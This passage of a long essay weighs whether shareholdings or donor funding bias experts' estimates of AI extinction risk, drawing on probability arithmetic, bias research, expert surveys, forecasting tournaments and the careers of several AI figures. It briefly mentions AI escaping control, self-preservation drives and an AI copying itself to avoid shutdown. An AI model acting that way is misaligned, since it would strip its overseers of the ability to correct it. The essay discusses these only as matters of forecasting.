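Any statement by the company head has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, which moves the reader from 50% to about 60%. None of his statements gets full weight, because none is clearly against his interest. This is a reason to be cautious about treating Amodei's warnings as a confession, and equally about dismissing them as advertising, because 1.5 is higher than the 1.29 for someone who gains only from alarm.

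### Ten experts who agree

Suppose a reader asks ten experts with the 60% bias towards "low", and all of them say "low". How strong this evidence is depends on whether their biases are independent.

If each expert's stake affects their estimate independently of the others', the likelihood ratios can be multiplied. Ten ratios of 1.278 give a combined ratio of about 11.6, so a reader who started at even odds should be 92% confident that the risk is low.

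But suppose a shared influence, such as an employer's culture or a field-wide fear of regulators, biases either all ten experts or none of them. Then 60% of the time they all say "low" whatever the truth is. The other 40% of the time they judge honestly and independently. In the low-risk world, all ten would then say "low" about 11% of the time, and in the high-risk world they almost never would. The overall chance of ten "lows" is 64.3% in the low-risk world and 60.0% in the high-risk one. The ratio is 1.07, so after hearing all ten experts the reader should be only 52% confident that the risk is low.

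One dissenter would make the other nine much more convincing. A single "high" would show that the shared influence wasn't operating, so the nine "lows" would count in full, for a combined ratio of about 1,900 in favour of low risk. This is partly an artefact of the model, because a real workplace culture doesn't stop influencing everyone else when one person resists it. Still, agreement is stronger evidence in a group whose members can openly disagree. This applies equally to an institute whose staff fear extinction and a laboratory whose staff don't.

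Unbiased experts can also mislead if an interested party chooses which of them the public hears. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015) mentions a juror who knows that a lawyer will find experts for her side, and who discounts their testimony without thinking them dishonest. Suppose a company consults ten independent experts and publicises one who said "low". Even in the high-risk world, at least one of the ten will say "low" 97% of the time. That expert's testimony then has a ratio of only 1.03, even though her finances would show no conflict of interest.

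### Why discounting leads back to the prior

In all these cases, a bias can at most reduce the ratio to 1. If an expert would have said "low" whatever the evidence, the reader has learned nothing from him and should return to her prior, the probability she held before he spoke, which was 50% in the example. Someone who started out 95% confident that the risk was low would return to 95%. Huang's interests are therefore no reason to adopt Yampolskiy's estimate of 99%, nor are a campaigner's grants a reason to adopt LeCun's 0.01%.

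Reassurance can itself be a sign of danger if the speaker has more to hide when the danger is real, but this exception is narrow. Suppose the speaker's stake decides the answer 30% of the time if the risk is low and 90% of the time if it is high. The chance of hearing "low" is then 86% in the first case and 93% in the second, so a reader who began with a 50% probability of high risk would move only to 52%. The speaker would also need a good idea of whether the risk was high, as tobacco companies had and AI companies don't.

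### Discounting an opponent but not oneself

The results of these calculations depend mostly on the 60% figure, which a reader who wants to apply them to a real expert has to guess. Ballantyne's paper is about whether people are entitled to such guesses. He calls it debunking when someone attributes a bias to a person who disagrees with them and gives that person's word less weight. He defines a bias as a tendency to go wrong, so a biased person may still be right on a given occasion.

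The simplest argument that an opponent is biased is that I am right, so he is wrong, and since he is as clever and well informed as I am, only bias can explain his mistake. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it would let anyone dismiss everyone who disagrees with them, including people who know far more. Yet it is common in the AI dispute. Huang argues this way when he infers ulterior reasons, and so does an activist who thinks the danger is so obvious that only money could keep LeCun from seeing it.

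Inferring bias is more reasonable when someone resists evidence that supports only one conclusion. Ballantyne accepts this inference about members of the Flat Earth Society, who have seen the photographs from space, and about scientists funded by the oil industry who deny what is known about the climate. No evidence settles the probability of extinction from AI in this way. At most, a critic could say that the evidence rules out estimates as certain as 0% or 99.99%, and even then overconfidence might explain such an estimate as well as a motive does.

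Ballantyne's most useful case comes from another philosopher, David Christensen. You are at a contest for young musicians and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own opinion of the music, because you already knew that parents overrate their children. But Ballantyne adds that if the father is a professional judge of such contests, trained to avoid favouritism, you can no longer assume that he is biased.

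A critic has to show that the expert has a stake and that such stakes distort judgement, and also search properly for anything that might counteract the distortion. Critics tend to neglect this search, which might turn up, for instance, an estimate the expert published before she had any shares.

### The bias blind spot

People can also debunk an opponent by assuming that they themselves are unbiased and concluding that any bias must be the opponent's. Ballantyne quotes the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who thinks he has more self-knowledge than a great many academics and admits that saying so makes him sound like "a bit of a jerk".

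Psychologists have found that the assumption is very widespread. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, described eight common biases to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each one, on a scale from 1 to 9. The students gave themselves 5.31 on average and the average American 6.75. Stanford students may be less biased than the average American, so a second group compared themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85) but still there. These students didn't claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination or fear of public speaking, failings that people notice in themselves.

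Telling people about a bias did little to help them see it in themselves. In another study, 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. They then read that 70–80% of people overrate themselves this way. Only 24% of the 79 said their ratings were too flattering, while 13% said they were too modest.

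The final study is the closest to a dispute between experts. Twenty pairs of students took a fake test of "social intelligence", and the experimenters randomly gave one student in each pair a high score and the other a low one. In 15 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. Students in these pairs thought that the score had influenced their partner's opinion of the test (4.30 on a 7-point scale) more than their own (3.57). The effect was modest, and a second question about "self-protective" bias didn't show a reliable difference. But Pronin and colleagues noticed that the suspicion came mainly from the high scorers, who thought that the low scorers were making excuses. AI executives may likewise notice resentment in their critics more easily than self-interest in themselves.

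Ballantyne draws on later research to explain the blind spot. People judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, and a biased judgement feels no different from an unbiased one. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so when a well-informed person disagrees, they look for what has distorted that person's view. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more self-interested than supporters of the decision did. If the same thing happens with AI, some accusations about motive result from the disagreement and don't help explain it.

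Ballantyne compares this to the position of a pilot flying a small plane at high altitude. Lack of oxygen ruins people's reasoning without their noticing, so she can't reassure herself by rechecking her fuel calculation, however sound it seems, and needs an oxygen meter. In an experiment with thin air a century ago, two scientists sat in a steel chamber until they were blue and could hardly stand. One of them complained in a note that "some bastard has turned tap" when colleagues let the air back in.

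We have no good instrument for measuring bias. Ballantyne discusses arguing against one's own view, but reports psychologists' warning that this can backfire, because people who try hard to think of objections often end up more convinced. Listing weaknesses did work for the business students in Babcock and Loewenstein's lawsuit experiment, so the exercise can help, but someone who has done it shouldn't assume that it worked.

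The earlier arithmetic shows how much the blind spot can distort a reader's conclusions. Suppose two readers each start at 50% confidence that the risk is high and hear the same two experts. One expert gains from a low estimate and says "low", and the other gains from a high estimate and says "high". A reader who assumed that each expert's stake decides the answer 60% of the time would stay at almost exactly 50%. But the first reader distrusts the industry, and assumes 90% for the expert who says "low" and only 10% for the one who says "high". He ends up 71% confident that the risk is high. The second reader makes the opposite assumptions and ends up 68% confident that it is low. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic, and each can point to a real conflict of interest on the other side.

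A person may fairly discount an opponent's opinion but not her own if he has a stake that she lacks and she has looked for her own biases as hard as for his. A bus driver with no investments can discount Huang's opinion on account of his shares, but a safety researcher whose salary depends on worried donors has a stake of her own. She may be right that Huang's interests distort his judgement, but then she has to discount her own judgement too, because she gains from alarm. Ballantyne warns that in such cases discounting opponents for bias will "explode in our hands". Both opinions lose weight, and she has to rely on the arguments and on any experts who have neither stake.

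*Bias defended*, a philosopher's reply to critics of his account of bias, argues that an unbiased person is generally in a stronger position to resist pressure from disagreement than a biased one. If one expert has weighed the evidence fairly and another hasn't, requiring equal humility of both would be unfair to the first and would probably make her estimate worse. This is true, but an expert can be unbiased without any good way to show it, and a biased opponent would also claim to be unbiased. A reader choosing between them needs some evidence of which one is biased before she can use the distinction.

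### Why bias is hard to tell from honest disagreement

Measuring people's bias would be better than guessing it, and political psychologists have been trying to do so for decades. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the two usual methods often fail. In one, experimenters describe the same study to everyone but change its result, so that it suits some people's politics and not others'. In the other, they keep the information the same and change which party endorses it. If people think less of the unwelcome version, the experimenters conclude that people's wishes have affected their reasoning. But, much as in the objection from the 1970s, the change also affects how well the information fits what people already believed.

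An honest researcher can fail the first kind of test badly. Suppose he thinks there is a 1% chance that a type of AI model is dangerous. He also believes that half of all studies are sound and report the truth, while the rest are flawed and report danger or safety at random. (These numbers are also invented.) If a study reports danger, he should give it only a 2% chance of being sound, because flawed studies would report danger far more often than sound ones. If the same study had reported safety, he should have given it a 66% chance. A colleague who put the chance of danger at 50% would give the study a 50% chance of being sound in either case. The first researcher's opinion of identical methods depends heavily on whether the result agrees with what he already believed, even though he has followed the rules of probability exactly.

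Someone who puts the danger at 1% should still raise that estimate to about 3% after reading the alarming study, because its result was three times as probable if the danger is real as if it isn't. A motivated reasoner would move less than that. This suggests that a better test for motivated reasoning is to measure how far people's estimates move and ignore what they say about the methods.

Differences in trust also make this test unreliable. If he thinks that only a fifth of the studies from worried institutes are sound, then for him an alarming result from one of them is only 1.5 times as probable if the danger is real as if it is not. An observer would see him count alarming evidence at half strength and reassuring evidence in full, exactly like the biased expert whose estimate fell a thousandfold in the earlier example. His estimates would be the same whether he distrusts the institutes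 because their past warnings did not come true or because he would rather not believe them.

The political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that the evidence for motivated reasoning in people's opinions about climate change fits equally well with people who want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are credible. They concluded that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare.

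Some experiments are better at separating people's wishes from these other influences. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* describes a series of experiments designed to do this, about President Obama's health-care law. Some participants got information by itself, and the experimenter varied how strong the evidence was. Assigning the stake at random, as the debating tournaments did, is even better.

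Even a perfect test of how AI experts respond to new evidence could miss a bias in their original estimates. A researcher might have settled on 0.01% in 1995 because he wanted his field to be harmless, and have weighed every result fairly since. His reasoning today would look impeccable, but it would still start from that biased estimate.

The reason an expert tends to say "low" may not matter, though, for deciding how much weight to give him. The reader in the example needed to know only how often the shareholder would say "low" if the risk was low and if it was high. Suppose an honest sceptic with no shares is so hard to alarm that he says "low" 92% of the time if the risk is low and 72% if it is high. His "low" has a likelihood ratio of 1.28, the same as the shareholder's. The reason matters for blame, and for predicting whether the shareholder would change his mind if he sold his shares.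 But a reader can ask LeCun what result would have led him to say "high", and Yampolskiy what would have led him to say "low", without first deciding what either of them wants.

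## Whether estimates follow stakes: surveys and forecasters with nothing to gain

If stakes lower estimates of AI risk, researchers at AI companies should on average give lower estimates than university researchers doing similar work. Some surveys ask where researchers work, which allows a rough comparison, but a person's employer is a poor guide to whether they have a stake. A professor may own part of a start-up, and an industry researcher may work for a tractor company that is not a target of AI regulation.

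### Company and university researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median was 5% for industry researchers and academics alike.

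Respondents also divided 100% among five possible results of building machines that match humans at every task. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful than academics. Their median was 12.75% for an extremely good result, against 10% for academics, and 30% for a result that is good on balance, against 25%. But both groups had a median of 5% for an extremely bad result such as extinction. If working for a company affected these researchers' answers, it seems to have made them expect good results more without making them expect extremely bad ones less.

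This is evidence against a large effect on the typical company researcher. If a salary from industry divided people's estimates by ten, the industry median would have been about 0.5%. But an effect as small as the one in the debating tournaments could easily go unnoticed. It would turn an estimate of 5% into about 3.6%, and someone who answers in round numbers would probably still write 5%. A median also doesn't measure the extremes. If the tenth of company researchers with the most shares all lowered their estimates from 1% to 0.01%, the median would not change, although critics have these researchers most in mind.

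Industry researchers were also only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, according to samples of respondents and nonrespondents that Grace and colleagues looked up. The overall response rate was 15%, so perhaps 9% of industry researchers answered. A rate that low could distort the results. In an invented example, 600 of every 1,000 industry researchers put the risk at 1% and 400 put it at 5%, so the true median is 1%. If 36 of the 600 and 54 of the 400 reply, the response rate is 9%, but the median answer is 5%. The survey could also understate industry researchers' estimates, if worried employees don't reply because they think their employer would object.

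Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take the survey after reading the questions because many took what he called an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues had tried to keep the survey's subject from affecting who took part by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in their invitations and offering $50. Only about a tenth of the respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans, so people with a long-standing interest in the subject didn't make up most of the sample.

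AI Impacts has run the survey four times, according to its *FAQ*. It published the latest answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, too early to show whether Anthropic's stock-market listing changed anyone's estimate.

On a related question, experts' answers differed clearly by employer. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States for the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. We would expect this gap if salaries made people think better of their industry. But people who distrust companies are also less likely to join one, and company researchers may have seen safeguards that professors haven't. Confidence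 in companies also isn't a risk estimate, since someone can think companies are irresponsible and still think extinction is impossible.

In the Pew survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 36% of female experts. This gap is larger than the one between employers, and money doesn't obviously explain it. Men in the field may own more shares, but hardly anyone would call that the main reason. If a gap of 27 percentage points can arise mostly for non-financial reasons, so can the 21-point gap between employers.

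The experts also worried more about governments regulating AI too loosely than too strictly. This is evidence against the idea that a general dislike of regulation keeps the field's risk estimates low, although a few influential researchers could still dislike it intensely.

University College London ran a larger survey in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities and research organisations. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risks. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. But a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues also compared worries across universities, companies and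 the public sector, but for the same reason, a difference there would not show that risk estimates differ.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They think it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step away. If this holds for AI, some of the most confident estimates, low and high, may come from people a little removed from the work, and an outsider could easily mistake their confidence for the effect of having a stake in AI.

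### Unfamiliarity as a rival explanation

Field's survey of 111 experts, which linked low concern to unfamiliarity with AI safety, also found that respondents' opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a tool that people can control. They tend to believe that future systems won't have goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Others see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and they expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

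People who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were less likely to hold the tool view. One of Field's terms was "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the overall link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

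Even a weak link between knowledge of AI safety and risk estimates complicates the accusation that money lowers estimates. Suppose that company researchers spend their days on products and read less about AI safety than academics do. They would then give lower estimates even if salaries had no influence, and a survey that recorded only employers and estimates would seem to confirm the accusation. Comparing company and university researchers who know equally much about AI safety would address this problem, but it could also hide a real effect of having a stake. Bénabou and Tirole's idea of strategic ignorance suggests that people with a stake may protect themselves by not reading about the danger. If so, their stake lowers their estimates by keeping them ignorant, and a comparison of equally knowledgeable researchers would miss that effect.

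Selection could produce the same link, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded his survey, so they knew the terms. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Discussing a related result, Grace and colleagues warn that people may think more about the subject because they are worried.

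Field also ran a small experiment that bears on whether ignorance alone keeps concern low. He randomly assigned his respondents one of four short texts, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on the danger of AI and a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. If ignorance alone were the cause, Russell's readers should have become more worried than WIRED's. Opinions hardly moved, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the ignorance explanation. The reading took less than five minutes, which may be too little to change the mind of a researcher who has ignored the subject for twenty years, and only 87 people got past it, or about 22 for each text.

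The most concerned respondents knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could also say that they fear AI because they don't know how it works.

Field comes closest to testing the effect of stakes in his results by occupation. The figures are average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means strong agreement. AGI here means AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists.

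| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were a little more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, as critics of the industry would predict, but less inclined to agree with the other three statements, which also dismiss the danger or the work on it. Industry made up about 16% of the sample, which is at most 18 people, so a difference of 0.3 would arise by chance about one time in three. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else on catastrophic risk is too large to be chance. Selection, greater knowledge or safety researchers' interest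 in keeping their own field important could each explain it, and the survey can't separate these.

### A tournament for forecasters

Comparing employers is difficult partly because nearly everyone who studies AI has some stake in it. Superforecasters have much less at stake. They earn that title through a record of accurate, usually short-term predictions on many subjects, and they don't need any connection with AI.

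From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the dangers from nuclear weapons, diseases, climate change and AI in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. At least half of the superforecasters therefore gave what this report calls a low estimate, even though they had no AI company to protect.

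The participants competed in teams for money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other and converge, but the groups mostly didn't. The prizes rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Money can encourage careful forecasts of a test score in 2024, because somebody can check the result and pay the winner, but not of extinction by 2100.

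Superforecasters have a reputation for sober judgement, which a forecast of doom might damage. The way they earn their title may affect their estimates more. Over short periods the world usually changes little, and in this tournament individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. People who habitually expect little change will therefore tend to do well and become superforecasters. That habit would lower their estimates of extinction risk even if they had nothing to gain from low estimates.

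By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The 38 included four about AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
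| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the people with less at stake underestimated it more. Forecasters without shares in an AI company gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, presumably because they honestly expected slower progress. If a company executive had given the same estimate, critics might have blamed his shares. The specialists' errors also count against the accusation of hype, because people who wanted to make AI look powerful should have overestimated its progress.

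The specialists gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Multiplying the ratios as if the outcomes were independent would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but the correct ratio is much lower.

The specialists' better record on the AI benchmarks may not come from better judgement. Perhaps they simply expect technology to advance faster than superforecasters do, which happened to be right for language models. They were also more optimistic about green technology, where their optimism made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with $4.50 from the superforecasters, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions,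 the two groups were about equally accurate.

The forecasters who were most accurate on these questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of existential risk than the least accurate ones. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

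### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament's participants may have disagreed because they hadn't examined each other's reasons closely enough. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024), describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven concerned specialists. For eight weeks they read, wrote forecasts and argued online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

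At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates said the arguments were not the reason.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, which the institute took as moderate evidence that they had not misunderstood each other. Eighty hours is far more than most AI researchers have spent on the subject, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for these sceptics' views, though it may help explain those of Field's respondents.

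They also agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by these figures gives a rough estimate of the risk they saw if such AI arrived, about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. The groups therefore disagreed almost entirely about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, whereas Huang's argument depends on nobody being able to build "god AI".

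The concerned group and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every respect, how often it would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The sceptics based their answers on the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The gap between the groups nearly closed when the question covered a longer period and a broader definition of harm. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or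 very low well-being.

Evidence due by 2030 seemed unlikely to resolve much of the disagreement. The participants looked for questions whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

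The study didn't test anyone's motives, though the institute mentions motivated reasoning as a possible reason why so much argument barely changed participants' views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. People may sensibly follow peers who know more, but conformity would produce the same result.

The institute chose people because they disagreed, not for neutrality or typical opinions. It found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. A reader who commented on the results thought the concerned group had more to lose by changing its mind. He argued that if AI safety workers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1% to 2% or 3% without giving up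 much. He thought the superforecasters might have biases too, but weaker ones.

### Low estimates without a commercial stake

The superforecasters' estimates weaken any argument that a low estimate is evidence of a hidden interest. If people with no shares in AI often arrive at 0.1% or 0.4%, an executive who gives the same figure may have reached it the same way.

Owning shares can still bias estimates. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 60 of every 100 informed people with no stake would put the risk below 1%, and that 75 of every 100 company shareholders do. If the groups are otherwise alike, the stake accounts for 15 of those 75 low estimates, and the other 60 shareholders would have given one anyway. Blaming money for every shareholder's low estimate would then be wrong four times out of five, but it would also be wrong to conclude from the 60 that money had no effect.

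The surveys also weaken the opposite accusation, that high estimates are self-interested. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. Most of them had published ordinary technical papers, few had thought a great deal about the subject, and AI Impacts had promised to anonymise the results, so they had little opportunity to advertise a product or impress a donor. However, Open Philanthropy also paid for that survey, and critics of its questions can fairly ask whether the wording raised the answers. In a related study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

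### The data a proper test would need

A better survey would ask everyone about the same event and deadline, and measure each person's stake. For shares, it would record their value, when the owner can sell them and, by Thompson's rule, how they compare with the owner's normal income. It would also record each person's other sources of income. A researcher who lives on grants from donors worried about extinction has a stake in the other direction, and counting her as a neutral academic would exaggerate the effect of company money.

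In the AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from roughly 1% to 20%. With that much spread, a survey would need about 800 people with shares and 800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the student debaters'. Field's survey had at most 18 industry respondents, so it could have detected only a very large effect.

Surveys need to ask about seniority separately from shareholdings, because senior staff not only own more shares but also know more and have spent longer among colleagues who think alike. Comparing people at the same level who joined the same company a year apart might help, because a rise in the company's value between those dates can make the earlier hire much richer than the later one for reasons unrelated to their opinions.

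The most useful missing data are people's estimates from before they were hired. Suppose company employees now give a median of 2% and academics give 5%. If the two groups already gave those figures as students, selection explains the whole difference. If both groups gave 5% as students and only the employees fell to 2%, something about the job must have changed their estimates, though it could be their colleagues or what they learned there. The Forecasting Research Institute already has a suitable panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere who make forecasts every month. If the institute also recorded their shareholdings and employers, it could see whether their estimates change after they start a new job.

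Respondents would need anonymity to admit to an estimate that their employer or donors might dislike, but their answers to the other questions could identify them. A chief scientist with $80 million in shares at a company of 3,000 people is easy to identify without a name. An outside organisation could hold the answers, record wealth in broad bands and publish only averages. But the bands and averages might hide a large effect on the few people who own the most.

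## What people and companies do when their stake changes or their words are costly

Old interviews and posts show what a few well-known people thought about AI before they switched employers, gave up money or became very rich, and they kept talking about it in public as their stake changed. Their companies have also made statements and choices that could hurt the companies themselves. The changes in stake were not random, and AI was changing quickly at the time, so every case has more than one possible explanation.

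### People who changed employers

If being paid by an AI company lowers people's risk estimates, Hinton should have sounded less worried at Google than after he left. In 2015, two years after joining, he told the New Yorker that he expected no human-level AI before 2070, but was "hopeless" about what governments would do with it. In March 2023, still at Google, he told CBS that it might arrive within 20 years and that AI wiping out humanity was "not inconceivable". He announced his resignation about five weeks later, and by December 2024 he put the chance of extinction at 10–20%.

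Geoffrey Hinton's public statements became stronger after he left Google, but he was alarmed before he resigned, so his opinion probably caused the move. GPT-4 had also come out that March, and at 75 he was ready to retire anyway. His own explanation is the clearest evidence about his stake. He told MIT Technology Review that he couldn't discuss AI safety freely while Google paid him, and Business Insider reported that he repeated the point when Andrew Ng alleged a conspiracy. Holding back in public isn't the same as giving a false estimate, and it doesn't suggest that Google's money made him feel safe.

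If Meta's money explained LeCun's low estimate of AI risk, the estimate should have appeared when he joined and risen when he left. In October 2013, weeks before the company hired him, he complained on Google+ that hype had killed AI four times in five decades. He was talking about exaggeration rather than risk, but someone with that view would probably have dismissed talk of superintelligence whoever paid him. At Meta he co-wrote a 2019 article arguing that machines wouldn't want to dominate us, because they hadn't evolved to. In June 2023 he told the BBC that fears of a threat to humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2026, after leaving Meta, he still wasn't worried.

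Yann LeCun kept his opinion after leaving Meta, which counts against the idea that Meta's money produced it. But this is weak evidence, because he exchanged one stake for another. His company, AMI Labs, works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves, as an alternative to language models. It benefits if investors believe that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and that belief is also one of his reasons for not worrying about them. However, he proposed the alternative in a long paper in 2022 and criticised language models for years while Meta was spending heavily on them, which was inconvenient for his employer. Selection explains this history better than money does, because he founded a company to suit an opinion he already held.

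Huang may provide another test. He had left Nvidia by the time Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). If he keeps his Nvidia shares, though, he still has most of his financial stake in the company.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's equity

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on policy and forecasting at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024. OpenAI was then asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth. After Vox reported on the agreements in May, OpenAI withdrew the threat, and he kept the shares. In June he told the New York Times that he thought there was a 70% chance that AI would destroy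 or catastrophically harm humanity.

In its crudest form, the hype accusation implies that nobody would give up money to stay free to criticise OpenAI. A man who warned of catastrophe to make money would have signed the promise not to criticise the company, because he could still have put the risk at 70%. The man who refused wanted to be able to say that OpenAI in particular was behaving badly. His refusal is therefore good evidence that he meant his criticism of OpenAI, but only indirect evidence that he meant his 70% estimate.

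A critic could point out that refusing made him famous and that the institute he now leads attracts grants from worried donors. But he couldn't have known in April that a reporter would take up the story. Thompson's rule of comparing a gain with someone's normal income also works for losses, and few people would risk 85% of what they own for a chance at fame.

The refusal makes lying unlikely but doesn't rule out self-deception. People give up fortunes for mistaken beliefs, and someone who has just risked his savings has a new reason to want the danger to be real. Coxon's resignation before he received his Anthropic shares has the same limitation.

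### Altman before OpenAI, and Amodei as Anthropic grew

Altman was running the start-up investor Y Combinator when he wrote his warning of February 2015, although he may already have been thinking about founding a laboratory. He later changed what he asked of governments. In May 2023 he proposed to the US Senate that an agency license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI had become far more valuable in between, so the change is consistent with the accusation that money makes people dislike regulation, but also with sincere worry about China, which many people in Washington shared by 2025. Altman gave no probability on either occasion, so we can't tell whether his risk estimate fell.

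In a 2023 podcast, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. Investors had valued Anthropic at about $4 billion that spring. He said 25% in September 2025, and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) still gave his range as 10–25% in October 2026. The following month, investors paid a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, more than three hundred times the 2023 figure. His own holding must have grown enormously too.

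His estimate stayed in the same range from 2023 to 2026, which counts against simple versions of both accusations. If estimates fell steadily as stakes rose, his should have fallen sharply. If he were using alarm to raise his company's valuation, he had every reason to go higher. The two pressures might have cancelled out, or he may have kept to a familiar figure because an executive who changes his probability of doom has to explain why. The constant range isn't proof of careful updating either, because an honest forecaster had plenty of reason to move as models improved and researchers learned more about controlling them.

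Anthropic arranged for its employees to sell shares early in 2026. Some investors couldn't buy as many as they wanted because staff preferred to wait for the stock-market listing, according to Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Like the mortgage managers who kept their houses, these employees evidently believed in their company's product, since people who thought the technology's power was mostly hype should have sold their shares.

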